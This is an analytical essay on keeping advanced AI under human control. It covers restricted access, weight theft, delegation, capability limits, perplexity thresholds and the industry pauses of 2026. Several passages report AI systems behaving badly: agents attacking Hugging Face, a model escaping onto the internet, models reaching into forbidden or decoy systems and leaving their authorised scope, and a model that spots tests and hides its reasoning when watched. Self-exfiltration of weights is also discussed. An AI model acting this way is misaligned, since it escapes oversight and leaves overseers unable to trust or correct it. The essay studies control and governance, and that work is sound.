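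Some independent observers thought the delay was justified, including the developer Simon Willison in his post *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026). The main evidence for the delay's benefit is still Anthropic's own count of flaws, and nobody can count the attacks that would have happened under an open release.

Developers can keep a lead of several months indefinitely by restricting each new model in turn, but the abilities available to everyone still rise, several months later. This works well if defences improve at the same rate. If there is no good defence against an ability, the delay only postpones the harm.

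### If somebody steals the weights

Theft of the model's weights can end the head start immediately. A thief with a copy can run the model without classifiers or logs, retrain it to stop refusing requests, and share it. The developer can't withdraw the copy and may not know that it exists. Anthropic can close the account of a partner who misuses Mythos 5, but it can't stop someone from running a stolen copy that way.

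Some defences rely on the size of the file that holds a model's weights. When Anthropic introduced stronger security for its models in May 2025, it described more than 100 controls, including a rule that two people must authorise access to the weights and a limit on how fast data can leave the computers that hold them. If the weights take up a terabyte and only a megabyte a second can get out, copying them takes more than 11 days, during which somebody may notice. Anthropic did not claim that these controls would stop a state that targeted it specifically. This is a large exception, because states have the strongest motives and the most resources to steal the weights.

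These defences also matter for controlling the system, since a model might try to escape by copying its own weights out through the same route. They may have to get stronger quickly, because a rival with a model as good as Mythos at finding flaws could use it to look for a way into the company that built Mythos.

Someone can also copy some of a model's abilities without stealing its weights, though more slowly, by asking it many questions and training another model on the answers. Shevlane suggests limiting how many questions each user may ask. This limit is easy to enforce on one account but harder when someone spreads the questions over thousands of accounts, so identity checks help here too.

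Expanding an access programme to help more defenders makes it less exclusive and gives thieves more accounts to try. If each partner organisation had a 1% chance per year of losing control of an account, the chance of at least one doing so in a year would be 39% with 50 partners and 87% with 200. Anthropic thinks that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals will probably need the most advanced tools. A stolen account is a much smaller problem than stolen weights, because the developer can see what the intruder does and shut the account.

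### What happens inside the company

None of these limits restrains a system run by its own developer. The attack on Hugging Face and the Claude break-ins all happened during tests, with no customer involved. A company that decides a model is too dangerous to sell may still use it every day to write code, run experiments and help train its successor. Those jobs need wider permissions than most customers would grant.

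A restricted release reduces some of a system's influence because fewer people act on its output, and it has fewer chances to persuade people or become essential to the economy. But the people it still reaches include those who decide how to train and supervise the next model, and a system with bad aims would benefit most from misleading them.

Secrecy can make this harder to detect. Thousands of outsiders notice and complain about odd behaviour in a model on public sale, but when only staff use a model, the company has to find the problem itself and be willing to act on it. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed that independent evaluators work inside AI companies with access like an employee's. He reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators. This improves sensing in Chin and colleagues' control loop, but whether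 it improves intervention depends on what the company must do when an evaluator objects.

OpenAI treats misuse by customers and misbehaviour by the model as separate problems. Its rules require stronger safeguards for a model of Astra's ability during development as well as before release. It also tested whether Astra would enter forbidden systems when a task was difficult. The National CIO Review reported that Astra kept to its task, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach decoy systems in 56% of comparable tests without the usual product safeguards. Limiting access to approved customers would not have changed these results. The two problems overlap because approved users get a version that refuses less. If the model's own restraint is weak, these users will depend more than others on their own precautions.

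### Who decides who gets access

The obvious objection to structured access is that it concentrates power, because whoever runs the service decides which hospitals, researchers and governments may use the best tools, and on what terms. Developers also have money at stake in these decisions. Fortune reported that OpenAI regards sales for cyber defence as a critical source of revenue, so a limited release is also a way to sell its product.

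Shevlane's first reply is that publishing a model gives people freedom to use it but no say in how others use it. If "democratising" AI means deciding collectively how it is used, publication makes that harder, because nobody can enforce such a decision afterwards. His second reply is that wide availability often helps people who already have power. If everyone could buy handcuffs, the police would still be the ones making arrests, and an employee with access to AI surveillance still couldn't impose it on the boss. Restricted access could even protect the weak, if a developer refused to serve a government that wanted a model for political repression.

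The handcuffs argument is convincing for surveillance, where authority decides who can use the tool on whom. It is less convincing for cyber defence, because a small clinic needs no authority over anyone to look for flaws in its own software, and it benefits from the same model that a bank uses. Access that no one can cut off is also valuable in itself, as customers outside the United States learned when they lost theirs on 12 June.

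Anthropic and its own government have each limited what the other could do with the company's models. Earlier in 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Department of Defense use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare, and the department designated it a supply-chain risk, as Bove reported. People who distrust the government will be glad the company could refuse, just as people who distrust the company will be glad the government could make it switch off a product. No court or legislature first decided who should have access in either case.

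Developers mostly answer the objection by agreeing that they shouldn't decide alone. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body might eventually run large security projects such as Glasswing, and has asked for binding rules that apply equally to all frontier developers. These proposals would meet much of the objection, but the present terms still give the company wide discretion. Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees a breach of its policies. A Spanish grid operator that wants the top tier to test its own network has to apply to Anthropic, an American company, which reviews the application with the American government.

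## Limits on the authority people give the system

A grid operator whose access has been approved still has to decide what the model may do. The model could recommend which power lines to shut down for repair, or it could shut them down itself. The model is equally capable in both cases, but it has far more influence in the second because the operator has given it authority to act.

### Capability and power

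*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a Knight First Amendment Institute essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, is the best-known case for relying on the difference between capability and power. Capability is how well a system can do things, and power is its ability to change the world. A system gets most of its power from people who let it decide and act, so institutions can withhold power from a very capable system. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and think this needs neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. They also call electricity and the internet normal, so the word doesn't mean that AI is unimportant. They expect controlling AI to become a growing share of people's work.

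In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue that many limits on a system's power lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. For example, if a hospital requires a doctor to sign every prescription, a more capable model would still need a doctor's signature.

Their confidence depends on three premises. The first is that adoption is slow, because companies have to turn a model into a product, people have to learn to use it, and organisations and laws have to adapt. They expect this to take decades, and point out that air traffic control still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the enormous cost of not replacing it. The second is that somebody is answerable for bad decisions. Doctors who let a chatbot make their diagnoses would face malpractice claims and professional discipline. The third is that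 people choose at each step how much to hand over. In *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, Unger and Narayanan (2026) apply this to research as well, arguing that full automation is only one direction AI could take and that developers could put more effort into tools that help people work together.

The essay covers a world with AI much more advanced than today's, but not what might follow it. Narayanan and Kapoor think the usual concept of superintelligence is incoherent. They acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if anyone achieves recursive self-improvement.

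### How the premises have held up

The wider economy still looks much as they predicted. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026), they cited the writer Derek Thompson's observations that US growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable. Their guide also shows how far use can lag behind access. Nearly a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used one on any given day. About 12% of doctors in a 2024 survey asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before. Those last figures predate the agents of 2026.

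Adoption has been much faster inside the AI companies. The share of Anthropic's research that Claude leads, for example, has risen sharply. These companies build the systems themselves, do most of their work on computers, and need no regulator's permission to reorganise it. Mistakenly giving a system authority could also do the most damage there, because the system may be helping to build its successor.

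The premise about liability has held up less well. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* (September 2026), written after the Hugging Face attack, Narayanan and Kapoor say they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions and underestimated how quickly capability could improve in fields such as cybersecurity. They want policymakers to clarify that AI companies are liable for what their agents do, which suggests that developers don't yet face anything as clear as a doctor's liability. Their view of the technical problem has also changed. In 2025 they wrote that controlling AI without aligning it didn't "even seem particularly hard". They now say that known methods would have prevented the attack, but that control isn't a solved problem and will keep up with capability only if companies invest enough in it.

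The one success they claim is that the agents' misbehaviour became public while the agents were still bad at hiding it and far from causing serious harm, so society had a chance to react. They admit it is still unclear whether companies will change their behaviour as a result.

People's freedom to choose is harder to assess. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. The donation experiment described earlier, in which Claude did better than professional canvassers, is some evidence against their prediction, although giving a few pence to charity is a small sacrifice. If AI systems can persuade people better than professionals can, they might also persuade the managers and officials who decide how much authority to give them.

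Institutions also have to be able to refuse to give the system authority. In their May essay, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, but admit that it requires many agencies to act together and that the US federal government isn't good at this. Their argument relies on ordinary policymaking, which they think works poorly in the country where most of the leading developers are based.

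### Losing influence without a breach

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, also think that AI systems will mostly get power from people, but they doubt that people will be able to withhold it. Handing over each task or decision may make sense to the person who does it, and competitors will be doing the same. People could therefore lose most of their influence without any system breaking a rule, hiding its aims or seizing anything.

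Economies, cultures and states currently serve people for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. These systems also depend on people's labour and thought, so they have to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and willing to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may be the more important reason, and that it is easy to miss because nobody has seen a society without it.

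In the economy, this influence works through wages. People can buy things mainly because they earn money by doing useful work. About 60% of US output goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. If AI does the same work for less, a firm that keeps its staff, or insists on checking everything the AI does, will lose business to one that doesn't. As wages fall, businesses have less reason to produce what people want. This need not make anyone poor at first. If people's spending doubled while the economy grew tenfold, it would fall from 70% to 14% of GDP. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. It becomes absolute if people can no longer afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses outbid them.

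Ideas have so far needed people to spread them, so a belief that destroyed its followers would eventually have no one left to spread it. AI systems that write, recommend and read text by themselves could remove that limit. Kulveit and colleagues give the early example of "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes hostile persona that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text ended up in training data. Later models from other companies adopted the same persona with little prompting. But people spread Sydney because they found it interesting, so this is weak evidence that AI systems could spread ideas without them.

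States need citizens to pay taxes, staff government offices and serve in the police and army. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, which limits what a government can order. A state that taxed AI companies and relied on automated security forces would need its citizens much less. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a state with those that live on oil revenue, which tend to be less answerable to the public. Elections could continue while politicians relied on AI systems to tell them which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws mean.

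Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one of these systems to correct another moves the problem instead of solving it. If the state taxed AI profits and shared out the money, for example, citizens who lived on the payments would no longer have economic leverage over the state, and the state would gain leverage over them. Companies can also use their profits to influence politics and public opinion, as the tobacco industry did for decades. Competition between states adds to the problem. Kulveit and colleagues quote a study of such competition by MacInnes and colleagues, who wrote that "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people".

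### What the argument still has to show

Institutions can protect people whose labour the state doesn't need, at least if those institutions exist beforehand, and this weakens the comparison with oil states. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one. Pensioners do little paid work, yet few governments dare to ignore them, because they vote. But these examples come from societies that still depend on somebody's labour, and pensioners have children and former colleagues who work.

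*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of Kulveit and colleagues and of a similar account by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, points out that such scenarios assume AI progress will continue without interruption while people lose their influence. That assumption needs its own argument, since AI development requires chip factories, power stations and paying customers, and a society that was failing its people might not keep supplying them.

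The strongest reply is that handing over decisions may not be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that delegation alone doesn't amount to disempowerment, because people may keep effective decision rights, replacements for the system and institutions that can change the arrangement. Kulveit and colleagues explain very well why people would keep handing over decisions, but are less convincing on why people could never take them back. A regulator can also remove the competitive pressure within one country by imposing the same rule on every firm. Kulveit and colleagues accept that such rules could help, but expect them to be stopgaps, because firms will try harder to get round a rule the more it cuts their profits, and no regulator covers every country.

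According to Business Today, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that he and the company's president, Greg Brockman, strongly disagreed with gradually handing control to AI. He added that preventing a handover would mean dealing with competitive pressure and with both accidental and intentional transfers of control.

### A hospital that delegates more each year

An imaginary hospital shows how both accounts could be right. It starts by letting an AI system sort referrals by urgency. The system does this well, so in later years the hospital also lets it approve routine tests, schedule follow-up appointments and adjust some drug doses. The number of decisions it makes doubles each year. The hospital requires a clinician to review the system's decisions and employs one clinician to do so.

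A proper review takes two minutes, so one reviewer can cover 240 decisions in an eight-hour day, without breaks.

| Year | Decisions a day | Time for each if one person reviews them all | Share one person can review properly | Reviewers needed to review them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 240 | 2 minutes | 100% | 1 |
| 2 | 480 | 1 minute | 50% | 2 |
| 3 | 960 | 30 seconds | 25% | 4 |
| 4 | 1,920 | 15 seconds | 12.5% | 8 |
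| 5 | 3,840 | 7.5 seconds | 6.25% | 16 |

By the fifth year, human review is nominal, although nobody decided to give it up and the rule requiring it hasn't changed. The reviewer can either approve a decision every seven and a half seconds or leave 94% of the decisions unread.

The hospital could review all 3,840 decisions by hiring 15 more reviewers, for a total of 16. If a clinician working alone would need ten minutes per decision, the same work would take 80 clinicians, so full review would still save four-fifths of the staff. But the 16 reviewers would be nearly the whole remaining wage bill for this work, and the next manager looking for savings would start with them. A rival hospital with one reviewer would look more efficient every year until something went badly wrong.

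As the system improves, it becomes harder to justify keeping reviewers. If one decision in 1,000 is wrong, a reviewer who carefully reads 240 a day finds a mistake about every four working days. If one in 10,000 is wrong, the reviewer finds one about every two months, and it is hard to stay alert that long. The hospital could sensibly have the reviewer read only the riskiest decisions, but if the system picks them, the reviewer will miss any danger the system has missed.

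Narayanan and Kapoor would point out, correctly, that this happened over five years, that people approved every step, and that the hospital is liable for the results. A regulator or an insurer could also have stopped it at any stage. But liability protects patients only if it falls on whoever decides how many reviewers to employ. If it falls on the reviewer, the hospital has somebody to blame, but the reviewer gets no more time to think. The case also fits Kulveit and colleagues' account, because every step was reasonable and the people in charge ended up with much less influence over what happened to patients.

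### When switching off does more harm than leaving it on

The hospital can still legally switch the system off at any time. In the first year this would be easy, because the clinicians who used to sort referrals still work there. By the fifth year, switching it off would leave people with 3,840 decisions a day. The one reviewer could make 48 of them, so almost 19,000 would be waiting after five days. Rehiring would take months, and there might be few qualified people to hire. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and workers to stop investing in skills as soon as they think machines will take over the work, so this shortage could begin before the system replaces anyone.

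Suppose the managers suspect a fault that, if real, will seriously harm 20 patients before anyone can confirm it. In the first year, switching the system off would cause delays that harm one patient. The managers should switch it off if they think the fault is more than 5% likely to be real, because 5% of 20 is one. By the fifth year, switching it off would harm 15 patients, so they should wait until they are more than 75% sure. If switching it off would harm more than 20, they shouldn't do it even if they are certain the fault is real. They therefore need much stronger evidence in the fifth year, although their reviewer by then sees only a sixteenth of the decisions.

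All of this can happen without the system resisting shutdown. The managers would face the same dilemma even if the system met all of Soares and colleagues' conditions for accepting correction. In Chin and colleagues' terms, the managers have lost some of their ability to change goals, because running the hospital without the system is no longer a goal they can plausibly reach.

Anthropic was able to switch off Fable 5 quickly in June partly because most of its customers could presumably wait or use another model. A hospital could also protect itself by keeping a second supplier. That would help in a commercial dispute or a technical failure, but not if the fault were in an underlying model that both suppliers' products used.

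### Keeping authority reversible

The hospital could avoid much of this by setting limits before it comes to depend on the system. The Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* proposes that the US executive branch should need Congress's approval before it uses AI in certain high-risk ways. Congress can't foresee every choice involved in such systems, and the Institute thinks simply trusting the executive would be unwise. A hospital's board could likewise require its approval before the system makes any new kind of decision. If every approval expired after a year, someone would have to show that the arrangement was still safe. A permanent approval would continue until someone challenged it, which people may lack the time or courage to do. The board could also limit the system to as many decisions as its reviewers can check, so that it could take on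 more only when the hospital hired more reviewers.

Separation of duties is the rule that stops a bank clerk from approving his own transfers. Here it would mean that the department that saves money by using the system doesn't decide how closely to check it, and that the system doesn't choose which of its decisions people see. Reviewers would also make some decisions before seeing the system's answer, since it is easy to agree with an answer already on the screen. In their September essay, Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar case for AI companies. They want standards for how these companies govern themselves, and they think controlling AI should become its own profession, as cybersecurity has.

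A fallback is only useful if people have practised it. If a tenth of the decisions are urgent, the hospital could keep just eight of its 80 clinicians, who could make those 384 decisions a day by themselves. They would need a way to recognise urgent cases without the system, such as a mark from the referring doctor. On ordinary days they could independently decide a random tenth of all cases, which would keep their skills up and show how often they and the system disagree. A few times a year the hospital could switch the system off for a day to test the plan. With this fallback, switching off would delay routine care but not emergencies, so the managers could do it on weaker evidence.

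All this requires about a tenth of the original staff, so a hospital that does it will have higher costs than one that doesn't. A health regulator could require it of every hospital, as regulators already do with backup generators. Rival AI developers in different countries have no common regulator. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if only some countries keep people in charge, the most powerful economies may be the ones whose people have the least say. They suggest tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make and the amount they spend without supervision, so that governments can at least see how much authority people have handed over.

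Relying on clinicians to take over also has a limit that no regulator can remove. The eight clinicians can do so because people have always known how to sort referrals and adjust doses. If a system more capable than any doctor designed treatments that nobody else understood, the hospital would have no one to take over from it, and would lose those treatments if it switched the system off.

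## Limits on how far and how fast capability may rise

A hospital could refuse to use a system so far ahead of its doctors that no doctor understands its treatments. Some people would apply the same reasoning to AI development as a whole. They would argue that if people can control a system only while its lead over them stays below some limit, developers should keep the lead below that limit, or at least approach it slowly enough to notice when control begins to weaken.

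### Stopping before superintelligence

Aguirre argues in *Control Inversion* that nobody could control a superintelligence, and he wants developers to stop before they build one. In *Keep the Future Human* he proposes a cap on the computation used to train a model. He also opposes combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence in one system. A program that predicts protein shapes may do it better than any chemist, but it has only that skill and runs only when someone uses it. A self-driving car acts by itself but can only drive. A system with all three properties could replace the people who supervise it as well as those who do the work.

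A cap on computation is attractive because regulators can count the operations in a training run without agreeing on what intelligence is. The largest runs also need many chips and a lot of electricity, which are hard to hide. But a fixed cap permits more capability each year as algorithms improve. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled annually. If that continued, a developer at the cap could do as much after two years as it could with nine times the computation today. Regulators would have to cut the cap by two-thirds every year to keep capability constant.

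Yudkowsky and Soares want an international treaty that bans superintelligence, because a single developer anywhere could build it. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill to outlaw it permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Casar wants to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control". Nobody can confirm that a system meets that description until somebody has built it, so a working ban would have to forbid something inspectors can measure earlier, such as a training run above a certain size. But as algorithms improve, it would again be hard to know in advance whether a smaller run could produce such a system.

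### OpenAI's limit relative to people

On 30 November 2026 OpenAI, one of the companies trying to build superintelligence, called for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman argue that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. This worry differs from the treacherous turn because it doesn't require the system to have harmful goals. In Yampolskiy's terms, people could no longer tell whether a car had taken them where they wanted to go or had decided for them.

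The limit would rise as developers became more confident in their safety methods and as people became more capable. It is unclear, though, whether people count as more capable if they can understand an advanced system only with the help of another AI system. If they do, the limit could rise with every new AI assistant, and people would have to trust those assistants.

Altman and Brockman also want developers to pass a series of capability thresholds only after showing that they have sufficient safeguards. They think the conditions for passing the first threshold should focus on monitorability, which has fallen as models have improved. They do not give a number for any threshold or name anyone to enforce the thresholds. They leave society to answer the final question of how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence.

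In 2023, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* had already suggested that developers might agree to limit how much frontier capability grows each year. The new proposal adds a way to measure that growth.

### What perplexity measures

OpenAI wants to base the thresholds on perplexity, which Altman and Brockman call their "closest approximation of model IQ", alongside other evaluations. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every possible next token. Perplexity summarises how well it predicts text that it didn't see in training. If the model gave probabilities p₁ to pₙ to the n tokens that actually came next, then

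perplexity = (1 ÷ (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ))^(1/n)

Suppose a model predicts two tokens and gives the right ones probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8. The product is 1/16, and the model's score is the square root of 16, which is 4. Its average uncertainty is the same as in a choice among four equally likely tokens. A model that gave every right token a probability of 1 would score 1.

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published its scores on 22 November in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He measured them on OpenAI's internal code and reported their logarithms. The third column below converts the logarithms back to scores, assuming they are natural logarithms, as is usual.

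| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What Pachocki associates with this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A recent model | 0.76 | 2.1 | Groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | Further transformative abilities, which he can't predict |

The main weakness of a cap on computation is that a developer with a better algorithm can get a better model from the same chips. Perplexity would reveal that improvement, because it falls as the model gets better. Pachocki also expects perplexity to remain informative after today's benchmarks are out of date. He thinks AI could produce a rush of fundamental advances in this stage of training as soon as 2027, and that work on alignment and monitoring probably won't keep up. He therefore wants companies to agree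 on a first limit and on requirements for going beyond it, such as developing a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning.

But perplexity leaves out much of what matters for control. It covers only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Pachocki acknowledges that reasoning step by step makes models far more capable without changing the score. The blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score about the same, although they are almost three years apart. In that time, METR's time horizon for OpenAI's models rose from minutes to hours. If developers had agreed in 2023 to stop at GPT-4's perplexity, they could still have made nearly all of that progress.

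A perplexity score also doesn't measure how many copies of a model are running, what tools they have or whether they cooperate. The agents that attacked Hugging Face would have had the same perplexity if each had worked alone.

Comparing models from different companies is also difficult, because companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models each give a sentence a total probability of one in 10,000. If the first divides the sentence into four tokens, its perplexity is 10. If the second divides it into eight, its perplexity is about 3.2, even though it predicted the sentence no better. Microsoft avoided this problem by testing its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's data and dividing the text in the same way. It reported a log-perplexity of 0.819, close to that of the model underlying GPT-5.6 Sol. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggested companies may need to measure prediction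 per byte of text instead, which would give both models in the example the same score.

Even a perfectly comparable score would not settle the hardest choice, which is where to set the limit. Nobody knows which abilities will appear at which perplexity, or how low perplexity can go, since part of any text is unpredictable. Pachocki expects that, near this unknown floor, smaller improvements in the score will bring larger gains in intelligence. If he is right, equally spaced thresholds could allow bigger and bigger jumps. The score also doesn't compare models with people, although OpenAI's limit is supposed to be relative to them.

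Perplexity is more convincing as an early warning. A developer can measure it during training, before anyone connects the model to tools, and a sudden drop would be a good reason to stop and test. Whether the developer should then continue depends more on monitorability, which is much closer to what control requires but is harder to measure when the model can affect the result. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026), when testers told GPT-6 Astra that somebody was reading its reasoning, the model wrote down much less of that reasoning.

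### Amodei's case for a slower pace

A developer may also limit how quickly it approaches a dangerous level of capability without deciding in advance where that level is. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) gave two reasons for doing this. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that the Hugging Face attack had shown what a badly behaved group of agents would try to do. Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a more capable group with the same faults could take over computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

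He thought that proposals to pause in 2023 made little sense, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. Studying them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Now developers have plenty to study, and he believes that an extra year or two to do so before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

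Amodei wants companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and then wants their governments to seek agreement with authoritarian ones. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* describes four possible levels of agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. Amodei opposes a full pause for now. In his second essay, also published on 30 November, he calls it infeasible and undesirable because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are large, and that developers can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe they could not.

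The second essay outlines a possible law that would require audits and evaluators inside the companies. It would also block companies from training or releasing models that pass certain thresholds unless they have better safeguards. To prevent full recursive self-improvement, the law would set a speed limit by making a company wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it to make later models more capable.

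Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself, which Amodei says it may lengthen. It has also delayed the start of its next model's main training by at least six weeks, from November to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reported that no safety incident prompted the delay, and that Anthropic had used the time to move staff to security work and fix over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

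### How much time a waiting period buys

Suppose each generation of AI systems builds its successor in half the time the previous generation took. If the first new model takes six months, the next four take 3, 1.5, 0.75 and 0.4 months, so all five take about 12 months. A waiting period between models would apply four times.

| Wait before a new model may help build its successor | Time added by four waits | Total time for five generations |
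|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11.7 months |
| 14 days | 1.8 months | 13.5 months |
| 60 days | 7.9 months | 19.5 months |
| 90 days | 11.8 months | 23.5 months |

The longest wait, 90 days, about doubles the total time and gives people most of their extra time at the end, when they need it most. The last three models arrive over almost a year, compared with less than three months without a wait. If the halving continued forever, all the models would arrive within 12 months, however many there were. A wait of any fixed length prevents that, because no generation can take less time than the wait. But with a 14-day wait, models could still eventually arrive about every two weeks.

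These totals would hold only if no work happened during a wait, but older models can keep working. In the example, the model that preceded the first generation works half as fast as the first new one. During a 90-day wait, it could do half of the work on the second generation. The new model would finish the other half in 1.5 months, so the wait would delay the second generation by about 1.5 months instead of three. People could also use the time to plan experiments or order chips.

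How long to wait before raising capability further depends on what people need to find out. OpenAI needed a week to trace the Hugging Face attack to its own agents. Two weeks would be just enough to discover something that obvious, but too short to discover a fault that appears only after months of use. Boaz Barak, an OpenAI researcher who thinks people should keep control, has a plan that would require a cap on the rate of progress. In *Being Against Handoverism*, thezvi writes that Barak doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one.

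### The pauses of 2026

Companies have already stopped some of their work several times, usually for a few weeks.

| When | Company | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Training that prepares its latest models for release | Two weeks |
| August | OpenAI | Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | Until 28 August |
| September | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Frontier training restarted on 1 October |
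| September | OpenAI | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved |
| November | Anthropic | The main training of its next model | At least six weeks |
| November | Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Until safeguards improve |

The August pauses followed the Hugging Face attack and came while OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI used the time to tighten security and run more tests. 80,000 Hours says Astra recognised about half of the tests as tests, and that the testers told OpenAI they couldn't tell whether the model was safe. OpenAI hadn't made the release depend on settling that question, and it released Astra anyway.

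The September pause, which followed a model's escape onto the internet, had a "real competitive cost", according to Altman and Brockman. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra that month after its own researchers raised safety concerns. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

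This decision was stronger than the August pauses because a test result stopped a product. But it limited only who could use the model. By 22 November, OpenAI's published scores included GPT-6.2 and an internal model with an even lower perplexity, so the company's models had continued to improve. Anthropic has likewise paused some releases while continuing to use its models internally.

### Whether rivals would follow

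Amodei says US companies are rarely more than a few months ahead of one another, so a company that stops alone for six weeks loses a good part of its lead. In July, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter that described this pressure and asked the US government to support international work on ways to slow frontier AI development as a whole. The signers asked for the ability to slow down but did not call for a slowdown now (full text in thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

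A law could bind every American company but not Chinese ones. Neither government welcomed Amodei's September proposal. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump refused to slow down and that an editorial in China's Global Times said the plan was meant to hold China back. China has some reason to be suspicious, because the proposal calls for cooperation on safety while keeping American limits on chip exports.

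The United States may lose less of its lead by slowing down than people assume. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow closely after American ones. They learn from American models' answers, published techniques and stolen secrets, so they would have less to learn from if American companies released less. A lead also depends on the ratio between competitors' computing power. If each step in capability takes ten times as much computation as the last, a company that gives up half of its computation loses only about a third of a step.

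However, the advantage of following shrinks as the follower catches up. Some of ChinaTalk's argument also concerns delayed releases, during which American capability would keep rising. A limit on capability would eventually need Chinese agreement, unless the United States was prepared to lose its lead.

Whether China would agree depends partly on how dangerous it believes the technology is. The New Indian Express describes a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute that models a race between two countries. When the leader pauses and the follower races to catch up, the race can end if the follower comes to think that losing control would be more harmful. Cutting the follower's supply of chips doesn't have the same effect. Suppose the follower values winning at 100 and thinks racing would raise its chance of winning by 30 percentage points, which makes racing worth 30. If it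 puts the harm from losing control at 1,000, it should stop once it believes that racing raises that risk by more than three percentage points. Evidence from incidents such as the Hugging Face attack could therefore do more to bring about an agreement than another export rule would.

### Whether anyone could check

As Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* complains, nobody outside Anthropic could see the original November training date or will see training start. The company also decides when its safety work is good enough to continue. The 14-day rule exempts research on alignment and security, and Anthropic decides which research qualifies. There is some evidence that the delay is real. In a filing of 26 October, Anthropic had told investors about a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there could have legal consequences.

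Amodei wants evaluators inside the companies, and compares them to the supervisors that some banking regulators put inside banks. These evaluators could help if they can see training records and speak freely. thezvi argues that companies have so far given evaluators less than the promised employee-like access, partly to protect trade secrets. Evaluators who see a violation also need someone with the power to stop it.

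Limits are harder to check between countries. The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, where other countries could detect them, but allowed them underground. The New Indian Express points out that a data centre training its own successor looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. Inspectors can count chips, but the count becomes a poorer guide to capability as algorithms improve. Perplexity is a better guide to some of that progress, but checking it requires access to the model. The first international limit may therefore have to be a crude cap on computing power, with more precise measures added if countries allow inspectors in.

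### Who gains, and who waits

Some critics think the companies want limits because they are already ahead. Outlook Business' *Anthropic Says AI Can Build Itself, Asks Rivals to Slow Down* (2026) quotes the researcher Gary Marcus, who said in June that Anthropic was trying to help its coming share sale by talking about an option it didn't plan to take. The sale raised $81 billion in November. Anthropic's shares rose almost 16% on the day it announced the training delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Tech Trenches notes that index funds also had to buy the shares that day.

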